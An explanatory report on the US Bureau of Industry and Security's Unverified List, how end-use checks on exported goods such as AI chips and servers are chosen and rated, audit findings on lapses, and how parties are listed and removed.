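# The US Unverified List and chip buyers who cannot be verified

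## What the Unverified List is and what it restricts

The Unverified List is a public list of foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government tried but failed to verify as legitimate recipients of American exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, keeps the list as part of its work controlling exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. BIS can add a party when it cannot establish through an end-use check whether the party is legitimate. An end-use check, which normally includes a site visit, examines who receives a US export and what happens to it. A listing rules out some of the easier ways to ship to a party and adds paperwork to the others, but it does not forbid trade with the party.

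The Unverified List is published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744*. In late April 2025 it had about a hundred entries under China, nearly two thirds of them with an address in Hong Kong. Many are electronics or trading firms with a single room in an office tower or industrial building, but Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou is also listed. The list also includes parties in Armenia, Canada, Finland and Germany. Changes can be small. For example, in October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added eight parties, three of them under China, and removed two.

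### The rules behind the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) works under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover more than exports from the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also covered when controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent but 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. The rules also cover certain goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology or software. An advanced chip from a plant in Taiwan can therefore remain subject to the EAR when one company in Singapore sells it to another.

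Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS lists the more sensitive items in the Commerce Control List, under codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Everything else subject to the EAR is classified as EAR99 and usually ships without a license.

When a shipment has a license requirement, the exporter normally applies to BIS, and officials review the deal before the goods ship. Sometimes the exporter can instead use a license exception, which permits shipping without applying if the deal meets certain conditions. Many shipments have no license requirement, and exporters record these as "NLR", for "no license required".

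*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the effect of an Unverified List listing depends on the export's license requirements. If the exporter has to apply for a license anyway, a listing adds little, because BIS already sees the transaction. If the exporter was counting on a license exception, it must apply for a license instead. If the shipment needs no license, it can go ahead only after the listed party signs a statement about the end use and agrees to future checks.

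These restrictions apply to anyone with a defined role in the deal, and the end user is only one of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes the following parties:

- the purchaser, who agrees to buy the item;
- the intermediate consignee, an agent such as a bank or freight forwarder that takes possession in order to get the item delivered;
- the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad that receives it;
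- the end user, who receives it and actually uses it.

Suppose a distributor in Texas sells laboratory equipment to a trading company in Hong Kong for delivery to a university in Thailand, and a forwarder in Bangkok handles the last leg. The trading company is the purchaser, the forwarder is the intermediate consignee, and the university is both the ultimate consignee and the end user. If any of them is on the Unverified List, the restrictions apply to the sale. This is why the list, which concerns end use, includes courier and logistics firms that don't use the goods they carry.

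### What a listing means

Whether a party belongs on the Unverified List depends on whether its bona fides can be verified. The rule in force, *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines bona fides as legitimacy and reliability in relation to the end use and end user of items subject to the EAR. In other words, the party must be a real business, and the goods must end up where it says they will.

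A listing means that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not verify a party's bona fides for reasons outside the US government's control. It is not a finding that the party broke the law. BIS may have found nobody at the address, or the company may have been unable to show what happened to the goods. In other cases the host government did not allow the check, and the party may have done nothing wrong. In its 2013 rule, BIS acknowledged that it may lack the information to show that such parties are involved in harmful activity. It also wrote that a party's inability to demonstrate its bona fides indicates a risk of diversion, meaning that goods may go to a prohibited user or use.

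A company may be on the Unverified List because it could not account for a shipment of controlled electronics, or because its government failed to schedule a visit. The first is much more worrying to an exporter, but the published entry does not distinguish between them. It gives a country, a name with one or more addresses, and a citation to the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone deciding how much a listing should count against a buyer therefore needs information from elsewhere.

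### The list beside BIS's other lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps three other lists of restricted parties. Exporters can search all four through the Consolidated Screening List, which combines them with lists from the State and Treasury Departments. The comparison below draws mainly on BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*.

| List | Ground for listing | Effect | Who decides |
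|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified List | BIS could not confirm the party's bona fides through an end-use check | No license exceptions; signed statement from the party before a shipment that needs no license | BIS |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the party acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | License for the items that the entry specifies, often everything subject to the EAR; almost no license exceptions | End-User Review Committee |
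| Military End-User List | The party is a military end user under the rules for certain countries, including China | License for a specified set of items; no license exceptions for them | End-User Review Committee |
| Denied Persons List | BIS has denied the party export privileges under the EAR's enforcement provisions | No transactions that the denial order prohibits, unless BIS authorizes them | BIS, by denial order |

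People most often confuse the Unverified List with the Entity List, but the two differ largely in the proof required. To put a company on the Entity List, the government needs "specific and articulable facts" about its activities or the risk it poses. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restates this standard. When BIS added 32 entities in September 2025, its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) announced a US government determination that they were acting against American interests. BIS makes no such determination when it adds a company to the Unverified List.

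The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. It consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. BIS can put a party on the Unverified List without the committee's vote and without evidence of misconduct. That should make the Unverified List easier to use than the Entity List, and it helps explain why its consequences are much milder.

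The Military End-User List is not exhaustive. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts armed services, national police and many intelligence bodies as military end users, along with others whose work supports military uses, and an exporter has to judge whether an unlisted buyer fits that description. The Unverified List requires no such judgment because it covers only the parties it names.

BIS does not treat a company as unverified merely because it is connected to one on the list, for example through a shared owner. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would extend the Entity List and the Military End-User List to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. The rule does not cover the Unverified List. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its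 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the owner of a listed trading company can therefore do business through a second company that appears on none of these lists.

### From red flag to legal duty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Unverified List with a notice dated June 14, 2002. At first the list was only a warning, and BIS told exporters in questions and answers about it that a listing created no new license requirement. A listed party's presence in a deal counted as a "red flag", BIS's term for a circumstance that calls for closer scrutiny. The exporter had to inquire further and could proceed once satisfied that the deal broke no rule. An exporter who still had doubts was supposed to drop the deal or put the facts to BIS, in a license application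 or a request for an advisory opinion.

In July 2004 BIS widened the grounds for placing parties on the Unverified List to include those whose existence or authenticity it could not verify. In August 2008 it expanded the Entity List and gave obstruction of an end-use check as one example of conduct that could lead to a listing there. Obstruction could mean refusing access, withholding information or supplying false information. But a company's refusal to cooperate was already a reason to put it on the Unverified List, so the same behavior could now lead to either listing.

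The rule of December 19, 2013, effective January 21, 2014, removed the overlap. From then on, BIS would use the Entity List for companies whose own refusal prevented a check. BIS also stopped listing firms just because they were affiliated with a listed party, and committed to starting a check on the affiliate instead.

The same rule gave the list legal force. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the public had raised concerns about how exporters should handle a red flag raised by the government. Exporters had been advised to inquire until satisfied, which is hard to do when the government's own inquiry has failed. BIS replaced that advice with fixed obligations: the signed statement, the loss of license exceptions, and an electronic filing for physical exports of any value. The proposal drew one public comment. BIS also emptied the list and started again, so the oldest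 Chinese entries in the April 2025 version date only from June 2014.

In October 2022 BIS opened a path from the Unverified List to the Entity List for parties whose governments persistently prevent checks.

### Advanced AI chips and the buyer's headquarters

An exporter of advanced AI chips needs to know who the buyer is, who owns it and where the goods are going. The main controlled items are high-performance processors under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under ECCN 4A090, the hardware used in AI data centers. The current controls include changes made by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to ship these items to China, including Hong Kong, and to many other countries of concern. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia,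 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with US headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transactions. Wherever the buyer is located, the exporter also needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese-owned company in Tokyo would therefore need a licensed sale for chips that a Japanese company there might buy without one. The new rule also requires a license for chips bound for a data center, wherever it is, that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with such headquarters. These controls depend on accurate information about who is behind a purchase. Front companies buy in their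 own names to hide the real recipient, and end-use checks are one way BIS can detect them.

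## Choosing and carrying out an end-use check

An end-use check begins with a search through shipping records, continues with a visit to the buyer, and ends with a rating in a database. Two groups of staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do most of the work. Export compliance specialists choose which shipments to check and keep the records. Export control officers, whom BIS posts abroad, visit the companies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (May 2026) gives a detailed public account of how they work together. It covers checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 (the US government's fiscal year ends on September 30), but the procedure it describes applies to end-use checks in general.

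### The five steps

The steps are targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

In targeting, a specialist looks for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. BIS issues guidelines each year on what to prioritize, such as emerging technologies or exports to regions of strategic concern. The specialist works from shipping records, license records and intelligence reports, and can pick shipments whether or not they needed a license. A supervisor approves the choice.

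The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and whoever will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. A buyer may therefore know well in advance that an inspector is coming.

Before the visit, the specialist also tries to get the paperwork for the sale from the exporter:

- the face of the export license with all its conditions, if the sale had one;
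- the export declaration or the matching record in the government's electronic filing system;
- shipping and sales documents, such as an air waybill, a bill of lading, a purchase order or an invoice;
- a product description, technical specifications or pictures of the goods.

BIS does not oblige specialists to obtain these papers. Without them, an officer has much less to compare with whatever is at the site.

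An export control officer normally carries out the inspection. For countries outside every officer's region, BIS sends a "Sentinel" team of two agents from the United States. According to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, such a team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week. That is five or six per working day, which leaves little time for each company. Inspectors try to establish whether the company is legitimate, whether it received the goods and, if so, whether it used them up or sent them on. They collect evidence such as photographs and shipping documents, then write a trip report and recommend a rating.

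The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system, which BIS originally designed for tracking investigations, and submits them to a supervisor. The supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check. In the reporting step, the specialist acts on a bad result, for example by opening an investigative lead or, after an unverified rating, nominating the company for the Unverified List.

### What the three ratings mean

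According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a favorable rating means that the end user is using the item in full compliance with the license and the regulations. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the rating means officials have detected no violation. This weaker definition is closer to what one visit can establish.

A check is unfavorable when there are signs that the end user broke the rules, for instance by passing the item to someone else or using it for an unauthorized purpose. It is also unfavorable if the company gave false information.

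A check is unverified when the officer cannot complete it. The company may refuse to cooperate or may keep the officer out of its facilities. The officer may be unable to find the business, or may find it but be unable to determine what happened to the goods.

Whether a result is unfavorable or unverified depends on what the officer can learn, so a company that diverts goods can avoid the worse rating, unfavorable, by disappearing. If a trading company's invoices show that it resold controlled chips to a firm on the Entity List, the result is unfavorable, but if the company has abandoned its office and nobody answers the phone, the result is unverified, even if it made the same sale.

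Unverified results are also more common than unfavorable ones, at least in the cases the auditors studied. Officers conducted 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS recorded as mainly concerning Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. A BIS official told the Senate staff that about a quarter of all checks end in an unfavorable or unverified rating.

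### Checking before or after shipment

BIS can check a buyer before or after the goods ship. A pre-license check supports the review of a license application, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have arrived or were due to arrive.

A pre-license check happens while BIS can still stop the sale, but the officer has no goods to inspect. The officer can see whether the buyer exists, whether its business fits the order and whether its premises could house the equipment, and has to take the rest on trust. A post-shipment verification can establish where the goods are, but if they are missing, BIS can only investigate and make the next purchase harder.

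The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nearly always checks after goods have shipped. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 completed checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54, or about 3 percent, were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it visited a foreign party before the licensing decision for fewer than one application in 500.

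Part of the explanation is that many shipments never produce a license application. If a sale needs no license, BIS may first learn of it from the export filing. This has become less of a problem for advanced AI chips because the November 2026 rule extended license requirements to more transit hubs. BIS now receives applications for many sales that previously needed none, so it can run pre-license checks on them, though it may not have the staff to do so.

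For a large order of AI servers from an unfamiliar buyer, it would be sensible to visit the buyer both before licensing and after delivery. The first visit could expose a company with no data center and no plausible customers. The second could confirm that the machines had arrived, but it would need to happen soon because servers are easy to crate up and ship again.

### Confirming a shipment of AI servers

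BIS's general tests cover every kind of export, so applying them to AI servers takes some inference. For example, a US manufacturer might ship 64 servers under license to a company in Malaysia that says it runs a data center.

The officer would first check that the company occupies the address and could use the equipment there. A room full of AI servers needs far more power and cooling than a typical rented office has. If the license names a different site for the servers, the officer has to visit that site too.

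Then the officer would count the servers and compare model and serial numbers with the invoice and shipping papers. If those papers lack serial numbers, the specialist would have to get them from the manufacturer before the visit. Someone can remove the processors, which are the valuable part, so the officer would also need to look inside at least some of the machines or watch the operator run a command that lists the processors installed.

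If the company says it has sold or leased 20 of the servers, the officer needs sales and delivery records that identify who has them now, and probably also has to visit that customer. If the officer finds all 64 servers with their processors and the use fits the license, the check is favorable. If 20 are missing and the company cannot account for them, the check is unverified. If the records show that the 20 went to China without a license, it is unfavorable.

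Remote use by Chinese companies, which the November 2026 rule also restricts, is harder to check. A rack of servers looks the same whoever is renting it, so the officer would have to see customer contracts and usage records and judge whether the named customers are the real ones.

Even a thorough visit shows only where the machines were that day. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a US manufacturer, to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, describes those companies as "cut-outs". If the allegations are right, confirming delivery to the first buyer would have revealed very little about where the servers ended up.

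### Officers and money

BIS has had few people to make these visits. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in Canada in late 2024. The officers worked from Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and each also covered the surrounding area. In countries outside those areas, BIS could do checks only every two or three years. Those checks depended on Sentinel trips, which had no budget line of their own.

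Because BIS conducted few checks, it left gaps in some places where diversion was a concern. Exports by four large US chip companies to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and press reports had named both countries as routes to Russia. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS conducted five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia.

Language is another constraint, because a check in China can depend on reading a company's invoices. The Senate staff cite a former BIS official who told a House committee that the agency had one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's time there, though this is one person's recollection.

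The number of checks has still grown. GAO counted 1,033 in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, and there were 1,840 in fiscal 2025. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks. Twelve officers were in post in June 2025, which works out to roughly 135 checks each over the year, on top of travel, scheduling and reports.

Congress has since given BIS more money, though less than the administration requested. The fiscal 2025 budget was about $191 million, judging by the comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, partly to raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, about 23 percent more than in fiscal 2025. President Trump signed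 the funding into law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026, according to congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for the enforcement unit's budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for 65 officials abroad. At the 2025 pace, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 checks a year. Staff would also have to choose and process those checks, and the request includes 57 new analysts for the Office of Enforcement Analysis, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

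The whole request for BIS was $450 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). In May 2026 the House committee approved the full amount in its spending bill (House Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill of the same title, dated November 12, 2026, includes about $414 million. Neither bill had become law by early December, when the government was running on a stopgap that expires on December 11. Lawmakers were mostly discussing another stopgap, which would keep agencies at existing funding levels into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The additional officers will have to wait at least until then.

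### How specialists pick their targets

More officers will help only if specialists send them to the right companies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in May 2026 that BIS had no consistent way of choosing end-use checks. Its auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks under review. Most gave no indication that they used the annual targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. The guidelines did not specify how far back to search for transactions. One specialist searched the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years.

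Checking an old transaction can still be useful because it may reveal a pattern of purchases. But it is a poor way to find AI servers, which may have changed hands several times in five years.

None of the specialists had carried out a risk assessment for their region. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so the auditors could not tell whether the specialists had passed over more dangerous shipments. Supervisors told the auditors they reviewed entries for accuracy, but did not mention comparing the selections with BIS's priorities.

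Specialists did much of the work by hand. They searched millions of shipping records a year, a job that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They tracked their findings in spreadsheets and compared data from separate systems. The software could not rank shipments by risk or pick out red flags. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to run their own searches and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

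BIS has known about these problems for years. In 2020 the same watchdog found that specialists selected checks in different ways, and BIS agreed to write standard procedures. In the later review, auditors found that the resulting guides covered data entry but offered little guidance on choosing targets. In August 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked for a demonstration of BIS's core computer systems, and its staff found that the systems dated from 2006 and had changed little since.

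In March 2026, BIS agreed to define a method for choosing targets, train staff in it and introduce a systematic process with red flags. It rejected a recommendation to study the cost of automated tools, saying that work on them was already under way, "pending available funding". The auditors accepted that answer and counted the recommendation as implemented.

### Missing records

A rating is hard to defend later if nobody can find the evidence for it. The auditors reviewed 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks in detail and found that the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of them (71 percent). Specialists had often kept the documents elsewhere, and they provided more of them on request for 79 of the checks. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

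The 71 percent figure comes from a sample made up mostly of checks that went badly, so it does not describe BIS's checks as a whole. The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavorable and unverified cases in their group but only 25 favorable ones, which they picked by judgment. Evidence matters most in the unfavorable and unverified cases, since BIS may use them to restrict a company's trade.

BIS's guidelines were partly to blame because they required specialists to put the trip report in the case system but did not explicitly require the shipping documents or the evidence from the site. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing photographs or emails that the inspector had collected, which made it hard to spot mistakes in the inspector's account. BIS agreed to revise its guidance, including on keeping the documents in one central place.

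### The dispute over a target number

The auditors also wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. They noted that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year, and argued that such a low share gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS objected that the vast majority of US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that others, such as farm products, carry too little risk to justify a visit. This objection is fair, so the useful figure would be the share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks, which neither side supplied.

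BIS refused to set a number. It said the right level depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an arbitrary figure would push staff to rush checks. The concern is reasonable, because an officer with a quota can fill it with cooperative companies near the embassy. But the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. They wanted a number based on risk and asked BIS to reconsider.

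Almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which BIS took as evidence that the checks work. The rate could mean that specialists were good at finding suspicious buyers, or that problems are so widespread that almost any method of choosing checks would find them. Only a comparison with randomly chosen shipments would show which explanation is right. Of the 132 bad results, 94 were unverified, so in most of them BIS had not established that anyone broke the rules.

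The missing number also makes the budget request hard to judge. GAO found in June 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and that its workload figures did not show how much staff time an end-use check takes. BIS also gave GAO no analysis to explain the staff numbers in its annual requests. Sixty-five officers is clearly better than 25, but without a risk-based target it is hard to tell whether 65 is enough.

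### Checks left open in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), released in June, covered all 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong that BIS approved in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Auditors found 99 still open in the case system.

Of the 99 checks, 23 had not taken place. The goods in those cases were worth about $1.75 million, and BIS had the auditors remove the item descriptions from the public version. Most of the other 76 had taken place but were still waiting for a specialist to rate them and send them to a supervisor. BIS gives specialists 10 days to do this after a favorable result and five days after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight of those had been open for at least two years.

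As a result of the delays, BIS had not put the companies in 13 cases on its internal watch list despite an unsatisfactory result, and in five it had not opened an investigative lead. BIS acted on the 13 cases only because of the audit.

The auditors traced the problem to weak supervision at BIS. The case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to open each record to see where it stands. BIS management did not know about the backlog until the auditors found it. BIS does not plan to add reminders to the current system because it intends to replace its technology.

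BIS disputed the auditors' conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China and Hong Kong, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work. It also blamed weaknesses on the previous administration. The auditors agreed that checks are only one part, but called them BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted exported goods. BIS accepted both recommendations and promised to set up quality controls and regularly update the assistant secretary for export enforcement on the outcomes of verifications.

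BIS created internal alerts for the 23 buyers nobody visited, so that those buyers would face closer scrutiny before receiving more US goods. It could not properly have put them on the Unverified List for the missed checks, because BIS itself had failed to make the visits.

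## Adding a buyer to the list and taking it off

BIS can put a party on the Unverified List only after a failed end-use check, and only if the party has a role in a transaction involving items subject to the EAR. BIS therefore cannot list a company just because it looks suspicious on paper, nor can it list a new front company that has yet to order anything. Even after a failed check, BIS does not have to list anyone, and it often doesn't.

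### Three grounds for listing

The criteria are in section 744.15(c) of the regulations, in wording that the eCFR dates to December 2013. The section gives three examples of failed checks that can lead to a listing:

- The company cannot show what happened to the goods.
- BIS cannot verify that the company exists or is authentic, for instance because nobody can find or contact it.
- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

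Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025), the notice for changes made that April, a company fails the check if it can neither produce the goods for inspection nor supply enough documents or other evidence of where they went. A Hong Kong distributor that has legally resold 16 AI servers could therefore still satisfy an officer with invoices, delivery records and a customer who confirms the purchase.

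When a company is missing, the officer typically finds nobody at the address on the export documents, and BIS gets no answer by phone or email. If a company has moved but still answers the phone, BIS has another chance to check it.

Host governments can block a check by ignoring BIS's requests, obstructing scheduling or refusing to schedule a visit promptly. The company may never learn that BIS wanted to visit.

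Since 2013 BIS has treated a company's own refusal as a matter for the Entity List, so it is not among the three examples. But BIS cannot always tell whether a company is refusing. A buyer that ignores three emails from a US embassy may have closed down. The examples are illustrative, so BIS can still add a party to the Unverified List when its case does not quite fit any of them.

### Less evidence than an Entity List case

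Officials need specific facts about a company to add it to the Entity List, but for the Unverified List they mostly need to establish that BIS tried to verify the company and could not. BIS acknowledges in its notices that it may not have enough information to add such a company to the Entity List.

Suppose a trading company in Kowloon takes delivery of 16 AI servers. Later, an officer finds an empty room at its address, and nobody answers the company's phone. That is enough for officials to add the company to the Unverified List, even if they don't know whether the servers are in a warehouse across town or in Shenzhen. To add it to the Entity List, they would want something like a freight record showing that the servers crossed the border, or evidence that the company works for a buyer already under restrictions.

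BIS publishes each change to the list as a final rule, which normally takes effect immediately. The law exempts BIS from giving advance notice or inviting public comment, so the party has no formal opportunity to object beforehand.

Because the standard for listing is so low, BIS will sometimes list legitimate companies. In December 2023 it listed Plexus (Xiamen), apparently the Chinese factory of a US contract electronics manufacturer. BIS removed the company five weeks later, after verifying its bona fides (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). If the listing was a mistake, it was easy to correct, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the consequences of a listing mild.

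### From an unverified rating to a nomination

An unverified rating is supposed to lead to two kinds of follow-up, only one of which is mandatory. Specialists must add the party to BIS's internal watch list, which flags it for closer screening when it appears in a license application. BIS told auditors that specialists should add the party within days of closing the check.

Nomination to the Unverified List is discretionary. BIS's targeting guidelines say only that certain circumstances of a check could warrant it. Holding back can be reasonable, such as when an officer expects to get in on a second visit or investigators don't want to alert a company whose suppliers they are watching. But with no fixed test, two specialists can reach different decisions about the same company when a check finds its office empty.

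The watch list may matter more than the public one for a buyer of advanced AI chips, because most of these sales now go through licensing anyway. A watch list entry should prompt the reviewer to look harder, but it doesn't warn exporters, who cannot see it.

### What followed 94 unverified checks

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General tested this follow-up in its May 2026 audit, using the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus.

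None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to an Unverified List entry, while eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. Over the two years, about one unverified check in 12 led to a listing.

Nomination is optional, so a low rate does not prove that anyone neglected a duty. But the specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of the other cases. If BIS had listed all 19, the rate would have been 27 of 94, or 29 percent. In the remaining 67 checks, BIS listed nobody and the specialists did not call it an oversight. Some of those decisions may have been sound, but it is hard to tell because BIS did not require specialists to record why they did not take a recommended action.

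One of the 19 cases looks like a clear candidate for the Unverified List. The company due to receive the goods was supposedly in Hong Kong, but it did not respond to the request for a check, and the trip report indicated that it had no premises there. The official who wrote up the visit recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

Specialists also fell behind on the watch list, where they had no discretion.

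| When BIS added the party to its watch list | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 60–180 days after closing the check | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 180–365 days after | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More than 365 days after | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Never | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| All unverified checks | 29 | 65 | 94 |

The longest delay was 706 days. During that time the company could have appeared in new license applications without the extra screening that should have followed its failed check. Specialists added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked whether they were on the watch list. BIS attributed the delays to the workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia and Belarus. Performance improved in fiscal 2023, which partly supports that explanation, but even then only about a third of the additions were on time.

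Specialists did better with unfavorable checks, opening an investigative lead for 31 of the 38. BIS officials said the other seven should have had leads as well.

Supervisors close each check in the case system, so they could have caught most of these lapses, but they did not consistently confirm that the follow-up had happened. In March 2026 BIS agreed to set consistent methods for nominating parties to both the Unverified List and the Entity List, to require a written justification when staff do not carry out a recommended action, and to introduce controls on supervisors' reviews. The written justification should help most, because staff could no longer skip a recommended action without explaining why.

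### How far the audit applies to chip buyers

The auditors reviewed every unverified check in their group, so the figures are reliable for that group. But the Russia and Belarus checks made up less than a quarter of the 2,988 in BIS's records for the two years. The published results also do not separate AI chips from aircraft parts or machine tools, so they do not show what share of unverified chip buyers BIS lists, or whether it treats them more strictly than others.

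The same failures are likely with chips, because specialists use the same guidelines and case system whether the goods are bearings or processors, and nomination is optional for both. The inspector general's June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong found similar gaps in the watch list. The strain caused by the Russia sanctions may not recur with chips, although the new license requirements for them could create their own rush.

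A rough calculation suggests that BIS is selective everywhere about which parties it lists. Roughly one in four checks ends badly. If half of those left the buyer unverified, the 2023 total of about 1,500 checks would have produced nearly 200 possible nominations. BIS added 84 parties from March 2023 through April 2025, or about 40 a year. A buyer's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that BIS has checked and cleared it. BIS may never have visited, or it may have visited, failed to verify the buyer and not listed it.

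### How a party gets off the list

A listed party that wants to come off the list must write to the director of BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, giving its reasons and information that supports its bona fides. The deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement decides and notifies the party in writing. The rule sets no deadline for a reply, and the decision is final within the agency.

BIS removes a party from the list when it can verify the party's bona fides by completing a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification. Good paperwork alone is not normally enough, and there has to be a transaction to check, either a pending license application or a past shipment. A company whose suppliers have dropped it because of the listing may have no new transaction to offer, so it may have to account for an old order, possibly the one that led to the listing.

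The rule's one exception is that BIS may accept another way of verifying the company if the host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check. The rule does not describe the alternative, so BIS decides what is sufficient. Losing its own records, or selling the goods to a customer it cannot name, does not qualify a company for the exception.

Removal from the Entity List is harder because it takes a unanimous committee vote. Few parties seem to apply for removal from either list. A Federal Register (2026) notice from May put the paperwork for removal requests at 300 hours in total for the two lists.

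Once a company is removed from the list, exporters can use license exceptions for it again and no longer need its signed statement. But BIS may have checked only one transaction, and the officer may have seen every server on that invoice without learning anything about the company's orders from other suppliers. A successful check also does not clear the company's owners, sister companies or next customer. BIS treats removal as separate from any decision about the Entity List, so it can still add the company to that list if evidence of diversion emerges.

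Entries do not expire, and a company that has dissolved is unlikely to ask for removal. Fifteen parties first listed in June 2014 were still on the list in April 2025, and some of them may no longer exist.

### What became of the 32 parties listed in March 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023) added 32 parties on March 24, 2023. Later notices make it possible to follow each of them until April 25, 2025, a little over two years later.

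| Destination | Added in March 2023 | Removed after verification | Moved to the Entity List | Still on the Unverified List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | 14 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Türkiye | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Germany | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bulgaria, Canada, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 1 | 23 |

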